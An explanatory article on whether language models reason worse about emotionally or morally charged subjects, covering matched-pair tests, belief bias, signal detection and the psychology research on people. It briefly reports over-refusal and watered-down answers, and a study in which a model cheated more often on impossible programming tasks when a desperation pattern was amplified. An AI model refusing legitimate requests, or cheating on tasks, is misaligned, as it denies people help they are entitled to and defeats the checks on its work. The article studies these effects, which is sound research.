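# Do language models reason worse about emotionally or morally charged subjects?

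## What does it mean for a subject to affect reasoning?

Every reasoning problem has a structure, which determines the correct answer, and a subject, which ideally doesn't affect how well anyone reasons about it. Over decades of experiments, psychologists have found that the subject often does affect how well people reason. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote, so researchers have begun to ask whether the subject affects their reasoning too. The question matters most for subjects that people find distressing, offensive, politically divisive or dangerous, because these are routine in medicine, security and law, where people increasingly rely on language models.

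A student scored 70 on one exam and 45 on another, and has a homework average of 90. Those three marks and the final exam each count for a quarter of the course grade, and the pass mark is 70. What is the lowest score on the final that would earn a pass? The four marks must average 70, so they must add up to 4 × 70 = 280. The first three add up to 205, so the student needs 75 on the final.

*TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026) puts the same question in the voice of a frustrated student, who opens with "Ugh, my teacher is such a jerk!", calls the 45 lousy and the class garbage, and swears before asking the question. The marks, the weights and the pass mark are unchanged, so the answer is still 75.

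Two such versions of a problem, with the same structure and the same correct answer, form a matched pair. If a model reliably did better on the calm versions than on the angry ones across many pairs, it would show a content effect, which is a difference in answers to problems that share a logical structure and differ only in subject or wording. Charged content is material likely to arouse emotion or moral judgement through its wording, its subject or the conclusion it leads to.

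### Validity and belief

Much of the research on content effects uses logic problems instead of arithmetic. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, even if the premises are in fact false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, most logicians hold that validity depends entirely on an argument's form, which is what remains when letters replace the words for particular things, leaving only words such as "all", "some" and "not".

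A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion about categories. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives a valid syllogism with a false conclusion: all mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is false. The paper also gives an invalid argument with a true conclusion: all flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers. Every statement is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. If it did, we could use the same form to conclude that mice are insects, since all insects need oxygen and mice need oxygen.

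Belief bias is the tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones, whatever their logic. Someone who reasoned this way would accept the argument about roses and reject the one about whales, and would be wrong both times. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) found a substantial belief bias in students. One valid argument from the study was "Nothing addictive is inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; so some cigarettes are not addictive." Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout keeps the same form but changes the conclusion to "some addictive things are not cigarettes", which nobody would dispute.

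For language models, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, express the bias as a single number. Write A for a model's accuracy on a given group of arguments. Then

CE = ½ × [A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible) + A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)].

Each difference compares accuracy when belief points to the right answer with accuracy when it points to the wrong one. A score of 0 means that plausibility makes no net difference to accuracy, and a score of 1 means that the model's judgements of validity always match plausibility. Bertolazzi and colleagues call this score the content effect. A task in the 2026 SemEval competition for language-processing systems uses a similar measure, which *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes as the influence of believability on a system's predictions.

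That usage is narrower than the general definition. A claim can be hard to believe without being emotionally charged, as with the claim that whales walk. A model could therefore show belief bias without reasoning worse about a charged subject such as a massacre, or the reverse. Findings about believability show that a subject can sway a model's logic, but they are only indirect evidence about charged content.

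### Three ways for content to be charged

With emotional wording, as in the grade problem, the subject is ordinary and only the tone differs. Dokme and colleagues rewrote whole problems in an emotional voice. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, left each question unchanged and put one emotional sentence in front of it. Rewriting lowered accuracy fairly consistently, but the added sentence mostly made little difference.

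Disturbing or dangerous subject matter can be described in calm prose. In *SafeMath*, Basu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) produced about 1,900 versions of problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school arithmetic problems, with harmful or toxic storylines. The topics include bomb making, fraud and child abuse, but the numbers and solution steps are the same as in the originals. Dokme and colleagues also separated disturbing content from emotional language by testing, besides their emotional rewrites, a set with gross, visceral detail but no emotion words.

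Dangerous subjects are a special case of disturbing ones, because much of the work on them is legitimate. Diluting a culture of anthrax bacteria tenfold three times leaves a thousandth of the original concentration, and the arithmetic is the same for orange juice. The anthrax calculation could be part of vaccine research or of an attempt to do harm. Legitimate work whose results or methods could also do harm is called dual-use, and it includes much of biology, chemistry and computer security.

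A subject can also be charged because people care about the conclusion, even when neither the tone nor the topic is upsetting. A table of figures on whether a policy reduced crime can be dry, yet some readers will badly want it to show a particular result. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach, or to avoid, a particular conclusion. It overlaps with belief bias, since people often believe what they would like to be true, but the two can have opposite effects. A smoker may believe that cigarettes are addictive and wish that they were not. Belief bias would then favour arguments that cigarettes are addictive, while motivated reasoning would favour arguments that they are not.

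A study of one kind of charge is weak evidence about the others, because each kind probably causes errors in a different way. Angry wording surrounds the relevant numbers with irrelevant words, which might distract the model. A dangerous topic may trigger caution that developers deliberately trained into the model. A model might also accept a welcome conclusion without checking whether it follows. The remedies differ too, since rephrasing a question calmly removes the anger but not a dangerous topic such as anthrax. Real requests can combine all three, as when a furious user demands proof that a rival party covered up a poisoning.

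### Wrong answers, changed judgements and refusals

Suppose that a model does respond differently to the charged version of a problem. What has happened depends on the kind of difference.

The plainest case is a wrong answer. The grade problem has one solution, so a reply of 80 is a mistake whatever its cause, and a model that gives 75 to the calm student and 80 to the angry one has reasoned worse on that occasion. (Whether the anger was responsible is harder to establish, since answers can vary for many other reasons.)

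A subject can change a model's judgement on a question that has no agreed correct answer. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier experiments on altruistic punishment, in which participants can penalise unfair behaviour at a cost to themselves. Emotionally charged descriptions led models to impose stronger punishments. The models might have overreacted to those descriptions, or they might have given too little weight to the harm when the descriptions were calmer. Calling the change an error requires a further premise, for instance that the rule in force makes the emotional detail irrelevant.

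A refusal is different again because the model gives no solution to assess. A watered-down answer is a milder form of refusal. For example, a model might respond to a question about the lethal dose of a toxin with general remarks on toxicology and leave out the number, which a grader could easily mistake for ignorance. Developers intend some refusals, but not over-refusal, in which a model declines a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one.

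How researchers count refusals can change whether a study appears to find worse reasoning. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 neutral problems. Given the charged versions, it declines 10 and solves 81 of the other 90. If refusals count as failures, its accuracy drops from 90 to 81 percent. If they are excluded, its accuracy stays at 90 percent and there is no sign of worse reasoning, although the ten it declined may have been the hard ones. Under either count, a person who needed those ten answers doesn't get them, but they can at least see that the model refused, whereas a wrong answer can pass into later work unnoticed.

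### Why a language model might be affected

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. It can then continue almost any document but is not yet a dependable assistant. Post-training shapes its behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that match people's preferences and penalises those that don't. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline or limit help with harmful requests. Developers may also remove dangerous knowledge from the text before training, and may add a separate filter that blocks harmful questions or replies. So when a chatbot fails on a question about a pathogen, the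 cause may be its reasoning, its safety training, a gap in what it learned, or a separate filter.

One reason to expect a content effect is that models absorb associations from human writing along with facts and grammar. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) starts from the premise that a model's expectations about text reflect human knowledge and beliefs, and that those expectations could affect its logic as they affect ours. To predict text, a model also has to track emotion, because an angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one. If people argue worse when they are upset, a model trained on their writing might reproduce those worse arguments.

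Researchers can measure some of these associations inside a model. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* identifies patterns of internal activity in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words. In one test, a user mentions having taken the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. The researchers varied only the dose. As it rose to life-threatening levels, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger and the pattern for "calm" grew weaker. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model cheated more often on programming tasks with impossible requirements. This result makes an effect on reasoning more plausible but does not demonstrate one, because cheating is not an error in logic.

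Learned caution is a second reason, and it has no close counterpart in the older psychology of reasoning. Safety training rewards a model for treating certain requests differently, and it could easily teach the model to react to a request's topic when only its purpose should matter. Bertolazzi and colleagues cite two relevant earlier studies. One found a direction in models' internal activity that represents harmfulness, and shifting the activity along it made models treat harmless instructions as harmful. The other found a direction for refusal. If merely mentioning anthrax shifts a model's activity partway along either direction, the model might refuse the dilution problem or answer it more vaguely. Whether it would also answer incorrectly is a separate question.

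There is also good reason to expect no effect, because a capable model may extract the structure of a problem first and work only on that. Once the grade question has become 4 × 70 − 205, it no longer mentions the teacher. Many current models write out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before an answer, which gives them room to do this extraction explicitly. Research on ordinary belief bias offers some support. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models and found that four of the most accurate scored less than two percentage points worse when logic and belief conflicted than when they agreed. However, their syllogisms were about uncharged subjects such as calculators and cars, and a model could still make a mistake when extracting the equation from an angry message.

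Models don't need feelings for a subject to affect their reasoning, because statistical association is enough to produce a content effect. A program that marks school essays, for example, might give lower grades to essays about war because the war essays in its training data were weaker. Anthropic calls the patterns it found "functional emotions", but says they do not tell us whether a model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think that even this term claims too much. They see nothing in Claude comparable to the way fear reorganises processing in people, where it narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They think the model has learned to represent the concept of fear rather than to be afraid.

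## How can an effect of the subject be told apart from other causes of error?

Matched pairs of prompts help only if the two versions differ in emotional or moral charge and in nothing else that could affect the answer. If a model answers a calm student correctly and an angry student incorrectly, the anger may have caused the error. But the angry message also contains more slang and irrelevant words, which could have caused it instead. The model might also have got the calm version wrong on a second try.

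### Matching the two versions

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested whether emotional stories sway models that decide cases by fixed rules. In one case, the rules require a credit score of 680 to refinance a mortgage and the applicant has 672, so the correct decision is to deny. One version adds a vivid story about insecure housing and personal danger. Another adds a passage of similar length (within 10 percent) on an unrelated topic, such as a botanical garden. A further version raises the credit score to 700, which makes approval correct.

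The garden passage is a neutral control. If a model denies the loan after reading about the garden but approves it after the hardship story, the extra length can't explain the difference. Researchers who reword a whole problem instead of adding to it need a neutral paraphrase for comparison, like the one Dokme and colleagues used. If calm rewording lowers accuracy as much as angry rewording does, the drop comes from the rewording rather than the anger.

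The changed credit score is a positive control, a change that should alter the answer. Without one, a model that denied every application would seem unaffected by emotion. The models in Chun and Elkins's tests passed 82.2 percent of these checks, so they usually responded to the facts. But they failed the rest, so some of their resistance to emotional stories may be a general insensitivity to what they read.

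For a fair comparison, the neutral version of a text should be about as hard to read as the charged one. Length is easy to match, and a program can check that the quantities are the same. Matching the difficulty of the wording takes more care, because sarcasm and rare medical terms can make a text harder to follow whether or not they upset anyone.

Plausibility is another possible confound, since charged claims are often unusually easy or hard to believe. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates plausibility from logical validity by using about 16,000 generated syllogisms that cover all four combinations of valid or invalid and plausible or implausible. A test of charged content would need both charged and neutral arguments in each combination. Otherwise, ordinary belief bias could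 be mistaken for an effect of emotion.

Information is the hardest thing to hold constant. A hardship story might reveal that a loan applicant has lost their job, which affects whether they can repay, and a caller's panic may be a clue to how ill a patient is. A model that changes its answer in response is using evidence, as it should. Chun and Elkins wrote their stories to be irrelevant to the rules, but they acknowledge that real applicants' stories will often be relevant.

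Even with perfect matching, some answers will differ by chance. Chun and Elkins measure how much approval rates differ between the emotional and neutral versions, and how often the decision flips within a pair. If the emotional story turns five denials into approvals and five approvals into denials in 100 cases, the approval rate stays the same, but 10 percent of decisions flip. Whether that is a lot depends on how many would flip if the model read the neutral version twice.

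### Counting refusals

Leaving refusals out of the count can hide worse reasoning, since the refused problems may not be a random sample. Matched pairs offer a way to check. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 neutral problems, and on the charged versions it gets 72 right, gets 8 wrong and refuses 20. Its accuracy on the charged versions is 72 percent if refusals are counted, but still 90 percent if they are left out.

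Each of the 80 charged problems the model answered can be compared with its neutral version. If all ten of the model's neutral mistakes were on problems it later refused, it solved all 80 of these neutral versions, and its accuracy fell from 100 percent on them to 90 percent on the charged versions. If none of the ten were, it solved only 70 of the 80, or 87.5 percent, and did slightly better on the charged versions.

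This kind of comparison can't show how the model would have done on the problems it refused. If it had attempted all 20, its total could have been anything from 72 to 92. Readers can at least work out that range when a study reports right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

### Ability and readiness to say "valid"

When a model has to judge whether arguments are valid, a change in its answers can be ambiguous even if it never refuses. Take these invented results:

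| Conclusion | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 84% | 50% | 67% |
| Unbelievable | 50% | 16% | 67% |

The model is right when it accepts a valid argument or rejects an invalid one. With equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, its accuracy is 67 percent in both rows, but it accepts far more arguments when the conclusion is believable.

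Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made under uncertainty, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to give one answer. On this account, each argument has some apparent strength. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but the two groups overlap, and the model accepts any argument whose strength exceeds a threshold. Write H for the share of valid arguments it accepts (the hit rate) and F for the share of invalid ones (the false-alarm rate). Its ability to discriminate is

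d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Since z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1, d′ is about 1 in both rows. The threshold is c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)], which comes to −0.5 for believable conclusions and +0.5 for unbelievable ones. Only the readiness to say "valid" has moved.

Accuracy alone can be misleading. If the model became more lenient still, and accepted 98 percent of valid arguments and 84 percent of invalid ones, its accuracy would drop to 57 percent while d′ stayed at about 1.

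The content-effect score that Bertolazzi and colleagues use has a related limitation. For the table above it comes to 0.34, even though the ability to discriminate is equal. Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, give the algebra behind this. With B for believable and U for unbelievable, the gap in accuracy between arguments where belief and logic agree and those where they conflict is

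½ × [(H_B + 1 − F_U) − (H_U + 1 − F_B)] = ½ × (H_B + F_B) − ½ × (H_U + F_U).

The right-hand side is the acceptance rate for believable conclusions minus the rate for unbelievable ones, here 67 − 33 = 34 points. The score can also miss a real loss of ability. A model would score 0 if it accepted 90 percent of valid and 10 percent of invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but 70 percent of valid and 30 percent of invalid arguments with believable ones.

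Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that belief bias in people is only a shift in how ready they are to call an argument valid. In one experiment, they gave two groups the same abstract problems, half of them valid, but told one group that 85 percent were valid and the other that 15 percent were. Rotello and Heit reanalysed the answers, treating the first group's as if they concerned believable conclusions and the second's as if they concerned unbelievable ones, and got accuracies of 74 and 44 percent. The problems had no believable or unbelievable content, yet the gap looks like a large belief bias.

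This interpretation has had several replies. In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) pooled 22 studies with 993 participants and confirmed that, on average, people distinguished valid from invalid arguments equally well whether or not the conclusions were believable. But individuals differed. In one of the studies, the 111 participants who had solved at least one of three trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. The 71 who had solved none had d′ values of 0.49 and 0.55. Belief seems to affect the reasoning of some people, so an average across many language models might hide a similar split.

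Another reply is that believable conclusions make all arguments, valid or not, seem stronger while the threshold stays the same, which would produce the same acceptance rates. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tested this by showing one group only believable conclusions and another only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that each group would set its threshold to suit the arguments it saw, so if believability changed only how strong arguments seemed, the two groups should have similar acceptance rates. Instead, the believable group accepted 82 percent of valid and 58 percent of invalid arguments, against 75 and 34 percent in the other group. The result favours a shift in threshold but doesn't settle the matter, because everyone had first done the same kind of abstract practice problems, which could have given both groups a common starting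 threshold.

Also, d′ may be the wrong measure for "if … then" arguments. Its formula assumes that apparent strength follows a normal distribution with the same spread for valid and invalid arguments. If so, plotting hits against false alarms at different levels of confidence should give a curve. It does for syllogisms, but *Modeling causal conditional reasoning data using SDT* (2014) found a straight line for "if … then" arguments.

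Signal detection also applies to refusals. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two small models on a test of whether they call an external tool only when they need one. The models' accuracies were almost equal, at 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool and the other usually did. Dong and colleagues see over-refusal as a similar problem, in which the model's threshold is too cautious. A model can refuse too often and still be good at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. Researchers have to test it on both kinds to find out whether it can tell them apart, because a set of only legitimate requests shows only how often it refuses them.

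### Comparing models before and after safety training

If a safety-trained model does worse on charged problems, the training isn't necessarily to blame, since the model may have done worse on them beforehand. To find out, researchers need to test the same model before and after safety training, on both neutral and charged versions. Here is an invented example:

| | Neutral | Charged | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
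| Before safety training | 80% | 76% | 4 points |
| After safety training | 85% | 71% | 14 points |

The training's specific effect on charged problems is the difference between the two drops, 14 − 4 = 10 points. Someone who tested only the finished model would attribute all 14 points to the training. Comparing only the charged scores before and after training would show the 5-point loss but miss the 5-point gain on neutral problems.

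This subtraction has the same weakness as other comparisons of percentages. Suppose that charged content lowers accuracy from 60 to 50 percent before training and from 90 to 80 percent after it. The difference between the two drops is zero, but errors rise by a quarter before training and double after it. Error rates are therefore worth reporting alongside accuracy. Refusals also need a separate count in every cell of the table.

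Finding a suitable "before" model is hard. When Chun and Elkins tried a model that had only been pretrained, it failed to follow their required procedure 68.3 percent of the time, against 0.2 percent for models trained to follow instructions. A careless grader could mistake those failures for bad reasoning. Post-training also teaches much besides safety, so the cleanest comparison would train two copies of one model on identical data, except that one copy also receives the safety examples.

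*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) comes close to this design but includes neither charged content nor safety training. Laubrock tested how well six models could tell German texts written by people from those written by AI, before and after post-training. Their sensitivity to the difference (d′) fell by 0.34 on average. But post-training made several of the models better at judging whether negated statements were true. Since post-training can help with one task and harm another, a fall in performance on charged problems is hard to interpret without matched neutral problems.

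Laubrock also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, and these distinguished the human texts from the AI texts even though the models' own answers did not. A worse answer therefore needn't mean that a model has lost the relevant information. He then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to otherwise identical training data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but were reversed on chat messages. A small amount of training can evidently change a model's judgement well beyond the examples used, and safety training examples might do the same.

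### Easy problems, selected problems and faulty rewrites

A test can miss an effect because its problems are too easy. Poddar and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every syllogism correctly when belief and logic agreed, and 99.2 percent correctly when belief and logic conflicted. Belief may have little influence on that model, or the syllogisms may have been too simple to reveal its influence. Using harder problems is a better remedy than signal detection, which doesn't solve this problem because z is infinite at 100 percent. Trippas and colleagues also found that the equal-spread assumption failed in the one study where people scored close to the maximum.

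Choosing only problems that a model has already solved creates the opposite error. Suppose a model always solves 80 of 100 neutral problems and has an even chance on each of the other 20. On a first run it solves about 90, and the researchers keep those. If the model tried the same 90 neutral problems again, it would solve the 80 reliable ones and about 5 of the other 10, or about 94 percent. Accuracy on the selected problems would fall from 100 to 94 percent without any charged content. To avoid mistaking this drop for an effect of the subject, researchers can run the neutral versions again after selecting them and use the second score as the baseline.

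Large sets of matched pairs usually depend on a language model to rewrite the problems, and the model can introduce faults. Dokme and colleagues checked their emotional rewrites with a program that looked for missing numbers, then with a second language model, then by hand. They found that 0.8 to 1.4 percent of the rewrites had altered the mathematics. Faults at that rate, if left in the test, could account for a drop of about one point but not ten.

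The rewrites had more faults when the emotion was stronger. When Dokme and colleagues trained their rewriting model to put far more weight on emotion, the share of rewrites that kept all the numbers and quantities fell to 66.5 percent, and at the most extreme setting to 0.2 percent. They used much milder settings for their main tests. A researcher who didn't check the rewrites might find that stronger emotion produced more wrong answers and conclude that it impaired the model's reasoning, even though many of the problems no longer had their original answers.

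## Do people reason worse about emotional subjects?

Since the 1940s, psychologists have compared how people reason about emotional and neutral subjects. People usually reason slightly worse about emotional subjects, but several experiments found that they reasoned better about emotional events they had lived through, such as combat or a terrorist attack.

### Agreeing with the conclusion

Janis and Frick (1943), in *The relationship between attitudes toward conclusions and errors in judging logical validity*, asked 19 people to judge whether syllogisms were valid, and afterwards asked whether they agreed with the conclusions. People made more errors on invalid arguments than on valid ones when they agreed with the conclusion, and the reverse when they disagreed. They therefore tended to accept arguments whose conclusions they agreed with and reject those whose conclusions they disagreed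 with.

Blanchette and Richards (2004) report in *Reasoning about emotional and neutral materials* that Morgan and Morton found the same tendency in 1944. But an attitude combines a feeling about a claim with a belief about whether it is true, and Blanchette and Richards point out that these early experiments can't separate the two.

In 1946 Lefford compared how people reasoned about emotional and neutral subjects, using syllogisms with identical structures. People made more errors on the emotional ones, which made controversial claims. *How emotions affect logical reasoning* (Jung, Wranke and colleagues, 2014) gives the example that homeless people are lazy. Lefford thought that such claims provoked a stereotyped response. But they also differ from neutral claims in how believable people find them, so ordinary belief bias could explain some of the difference in errors.

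Pleasant conclusions can mislead people too. In *The effects of emotional value of conclusions upon distortion in syllogistic reasoning*, Kaufmann and Goldstein (1967) found that people accepted invalid syllogisms more often than they rejected valid ones. The gap was widest for emotionally positive arguments whose conclusions were about "some" members of a category.

The 1983 experiments by Evans and colleagues showed how strong the effect of belief can be without any attempt to arouse emotion. Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015) gives these acceptance rates:

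| Conclusion | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | 92% | 92% |
| Unbelievable | 46% | 8% |

When the conclusion was believable, validity made no difference. These students would get ½ × [(0.92 − 0.46) + (0.92 − 0.08)] = 0.65 out of 1 on the content-effect score that Bertolazzi and colleagues use for language models.

Evans and colleagues found a substantial bias even after controlling for the possibility that the students had reasoned properly from misread premises, for instance by taking "all A are B" to mean that all B are A as well. In all three of their experiments, belief mattered more for invalid arguments than for valid ones.

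Newstead, Pollard and colleagues discuss two explanations for this pattern in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. One is that people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find it unbelievable. The other is that they misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. A third explanation, from signal detection theory, is a shift in people's readiness to say "valid".

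### Giving neutral words an emotional charge

Blanchette and Richards wanted to separate the effect of emotion from the effects of other differences between topics. They used "if … then" statements, from which people can draw four kinds of inference. Their example is "If a person rides a bicycle, then she burns calories."

| Inference | Example | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | Chris is riding a bicycle, so she is burning calories | Yes |
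| Modus tollens | Chris is not burning calories, so she is not riding a bicycle | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent | Chris is not riding a bicycle, so she is not burning calories | No |
| Affirming the consequent | Chris is burning calories, so she is riding a bicycle | No |

The last two are invalid because Chris could be burning calories by running.

In the first experiment, people drew more invalid inferences from statements with emotional words than from statements with neutral ones. One emotional statement was that if someone is in a tragic situation, she cries, and one neutral statement was that if someone is an actor, he is an extrovert. But these examples differ in more than emotion. Tragedy is a common cause of crying, so it is easy to infer a tragedy when someone cries, whereas few people would infer that an extrovert is an actor.

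The second experiment avoided this problem by using classical conditioning, in which people learn to associate one thing with another through repeated pairing. Blanchette and Richards repeatedly showed participants neutral words alongside pleasant, unpleasant or neutral pictures. They varied the pairings, so a word that became unpleasant for one participant became pleasant or stayed neutral for another. Participants then reasoned about statements containing those words, and again drew more invalid inferences when the words had become pleasant or unpleasant.

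Every condition used the same words, so their meaning, familiarity and length can't explain the difference. Ordinary matched pairs of texts don't rule out these explanations, because the charged version always contains some different words.

The effect is small. In a follow-up, 32 students and staff at the University of Manchester judged whether each conclusion followed logically, with an on-screen reminder to ignore whether it was true. One pair of statements attributed a child's behavioural difficulties to too much sugar in the neutral version and to sexual abuse in the emotional one. Participants answered 72 percent of the neutral problems correctly and 68 percent of the emotional ones. On problems with conditioned words, such as "If someone is an author, then he creates texts", they answered 79 percent correctly when the words had been conditioned with neutral photographs and 74 percent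 when the photographs were unpleasant.

The conditioning was weak. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), people gave the words an average of 5.59 after neutral photographs and 5.15 after unpleasant ones, so even the "negative" words stayed on the positive side of the scale. Surprisingly, this slight change in feeling lowered accuracy by five percentage points. A second group, of 22 people, showed a similar pattern, with 74 percent correct for neutral words, 70 percent for positive and 66 percent for negative. Only the difference between negative and neutral was statistically significant. The emotional charge didn't affect this group's confidence in their answers, which suggests that they didn't notice any loss of accuracy.

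### Subjects people have lived through

After bombers attacked London's transport system in July 2005, Blanchette, Richards and colleagues (2007), in *Reasoning about emotional contents following shocking terrorist attacks*, tested people there within a week and again six months later, along with people in Manchester and in London, Canada. The tests used syllogisms that were neutral, emotional in a general way, or about terrorism. Overall, people did best on the neutral ones, but those in London, England, gave more logically valid answers about terrorism and relied less on their beliefs, even though they reported stronger emotions.

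The researchers couldn't assign people to cities at random, so the Londoners may have differed from the others in some other way. But the result can't be explained by the Londoners being better at logic in general. *Dissociable Neural Systems Underwrite Logical Reasoning in the Context of Induced Emotions* (Smith, Vartanian and Goel, 2014) reports that the people exposed to the attacks still did worse on emotional problems unrelated to terrorism.

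War veterans showed a similar advantage. In *The Effect of Emotion on Syllogistic Reasoning*, Blanchette and Campbell (2005) tested 30 British veterans aged 40 to 89, whose service ranged from the Second World War to the Gulf War. Each veteran judged 24 syllogisms, which presented each of eight logical forms in a neutral version, a generally emotional version and a version about combat. One neutral syllogism began with the premise that some schools are nice buildings, a generally emotional one began with children who have leukaemia, and a combat one began with deaths from friendly fire. The veterans judged the combat syllogisms most accurately. Blanchette and Campbell published the study in a journal as *Reasoning about highly emotional topics* (2012).

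Overall, the veterans did little better than guessing. They were right 66 percent of the time when logic and belief agreed and 39 percent when the two conflicted, an average of about 52 percent, while guessing would give 50. Their advantage on combat problems therefore might not appear in people who reason well to begin with. It was also smaller in veterans who had seen more intense combat (a correlation of −0.40).

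Offensive subjects can also reduce belief bias in people with no such experience. In an experiment that Goel and Vartanian published in 2011, people showed the usual belief bias on neutral syllogisms but relied less on their beliefs when the content was emotionally charged. According to Smith and colleagues' summary, people reasoned better about politically incorrect material than about other material when logic and belief conflicted. This does not necessarily mean greater accuracy overall, because relying less on belief helps when belief is misleading but removes some help when belief points to the right answer.

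### The reasoner's mood

All these experiments varied what people reasoned about. In 1996, Oaksford and colleagues instead tested whether people's mood affects how well they reason. They used the selection task, a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in which people choose which cards to turn over to check an "if P then Q" rule. The researchers put some people in a good or bad mood, and both groups did worse than people in a neutral mood.

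Jung and colleagues varied both mood and subject. They gave students a short intelligence test and told them, regardless of their real scores, that they had done worse than average, about average or better than average. Thirty students, ten in each group, then tried selection tasks about success, failure or neutral matters. They solved only 5 percent of the tasks, so Jung and colleagues scored how far each student's choices tended towards looking for counterexamples to the rule, as logic requires. On a scale from −2 to 2, the mean score was 0.64 for students told they had done about average, 0.43 for those told they had done better and −0.03 for those told they had done worse. The subject of the rule made no significant difference, though the task was so hard that an effect could easily have gone undetected.

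Another 30 students received the same false feedback and judged "if … then" inferences, which are easier. The neutral group got 31 percent wrong, the success group 40 percent and the failure group 45 percent. The subject of the problems had a smaller effect. Unexpectedly, students made the fewest errors on negative content (36 percent), followed by neutral (39 percent) and positive (42 percent). Mood and subject didn't interact, so the failure group's disadvantage was no greater on problems about failing than on other problems.

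Tiredness, as well as the feedback, may have contributed to the difference between the groups. To make the feedback convincing, Jung and colleagues gave the failure group the hardest test questions and the successful group the easiest, so the failure group may have started the reasoning problems more tired as well as more dejected.

Mood induction may impair reasoning just by having people think and talk about something else beforehand, whether or not it is upsetting. Perham and Rosser, in *"Not Thinking" Helps Reasoning*, describe earlier evidence that people did as badly on selection tasks after neutral mood-induction material as after negative material, and they extend the finding to syllogisms.

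Smith and colleagues induced emotion more briefly by showing a picture before each neutral syllogism. People answered correctly 70 percent of the time after neutral pictures, 64 percent after negative ones and 63 percent after positive ones. The differences were not statistically significant, but with 14 participants the experiment could have missed a real effect of that size.

### Phobias and exam nerves

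Jung and colleagues also recruited people who were already afraid of something. They gave "if … then" problems about spiders, other unpleasant subjects and neutral subjects to nine students with a spider phobia and seven without. The error rates were:

| | Neutral | Other unpleasant | Spiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider phobia (9 people) | 37% | 35% | 43% |
| No phobia (7 people) | 22% | 34% | 29% |

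The students with a phobia did worst on spiders, while the others did worst on the other unpleasant subjects. This was the only one of the four experiments in which a person's emotional state and the subject interacted. Jung and colleagues consider the result reliable because it reached statistical significance despite the small groups. That is a weak defence, because only large differences can reach significance in a small experiment, so significant results tend to overstate the real difference. The comparison between spider and neutral problems among the phobic students, which matters most here, narrowly missed significance.

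The problems weren't closely matched either. One spider statement was that a person who sees a toy spider is scared witless, and one neutral statement was that a craftsman has served an apprenticeship. To someone without a phobia, the first is plainly false and the second is reasonable, so the two groups may have differed in their beliefs as well as their fears.

Jung and colleagues compared 17 women with exam anxiety to 17 without it. Both groups did worst on problems about exams. Together they got 45 percent of these wrong, compared with 37 percent for other unpleasant subjects and 38 percent for neutral ones. Since all 34 women were students, exams may have been a sensitive subject even for those without exam anxiety.

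Studies of people with psychological illnesses also conflict. Jung and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment in which depressed people did worse on syllogisms than people without depression. In other experiments, patients with depression and highly anxious students reasoned better than comparison groups and showed no belief bias.

### Emotional wording and bad arguments

Emotional wording can affect people's judgement even when the subject is not emotional. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, took 200 short arguments with well-known flaws, such as circular reasoning or attacking the speaker instead of the claim. They had language models write 800 versions that were more emotional, adding a vivid image, a personal story or loaded words. For example, one model added "sadly", "heartbreakingly" and "tragically" to the circular argument that being overweight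 shortens life because it is unhealthy.

Three people judged each argument, choosing one of five types of flaw or none. They detected some flaw in 91 percent of the original arguments and 86 percent of the emotional versions. They were also worse at naming the right flaw in the emotional versions. Their F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false identifications and has a maximum of 1, fell 14.5 percent, from 0.56 to about 0.48. However, the emotional versions were rated only 0.04 standard deviations more persuasive.

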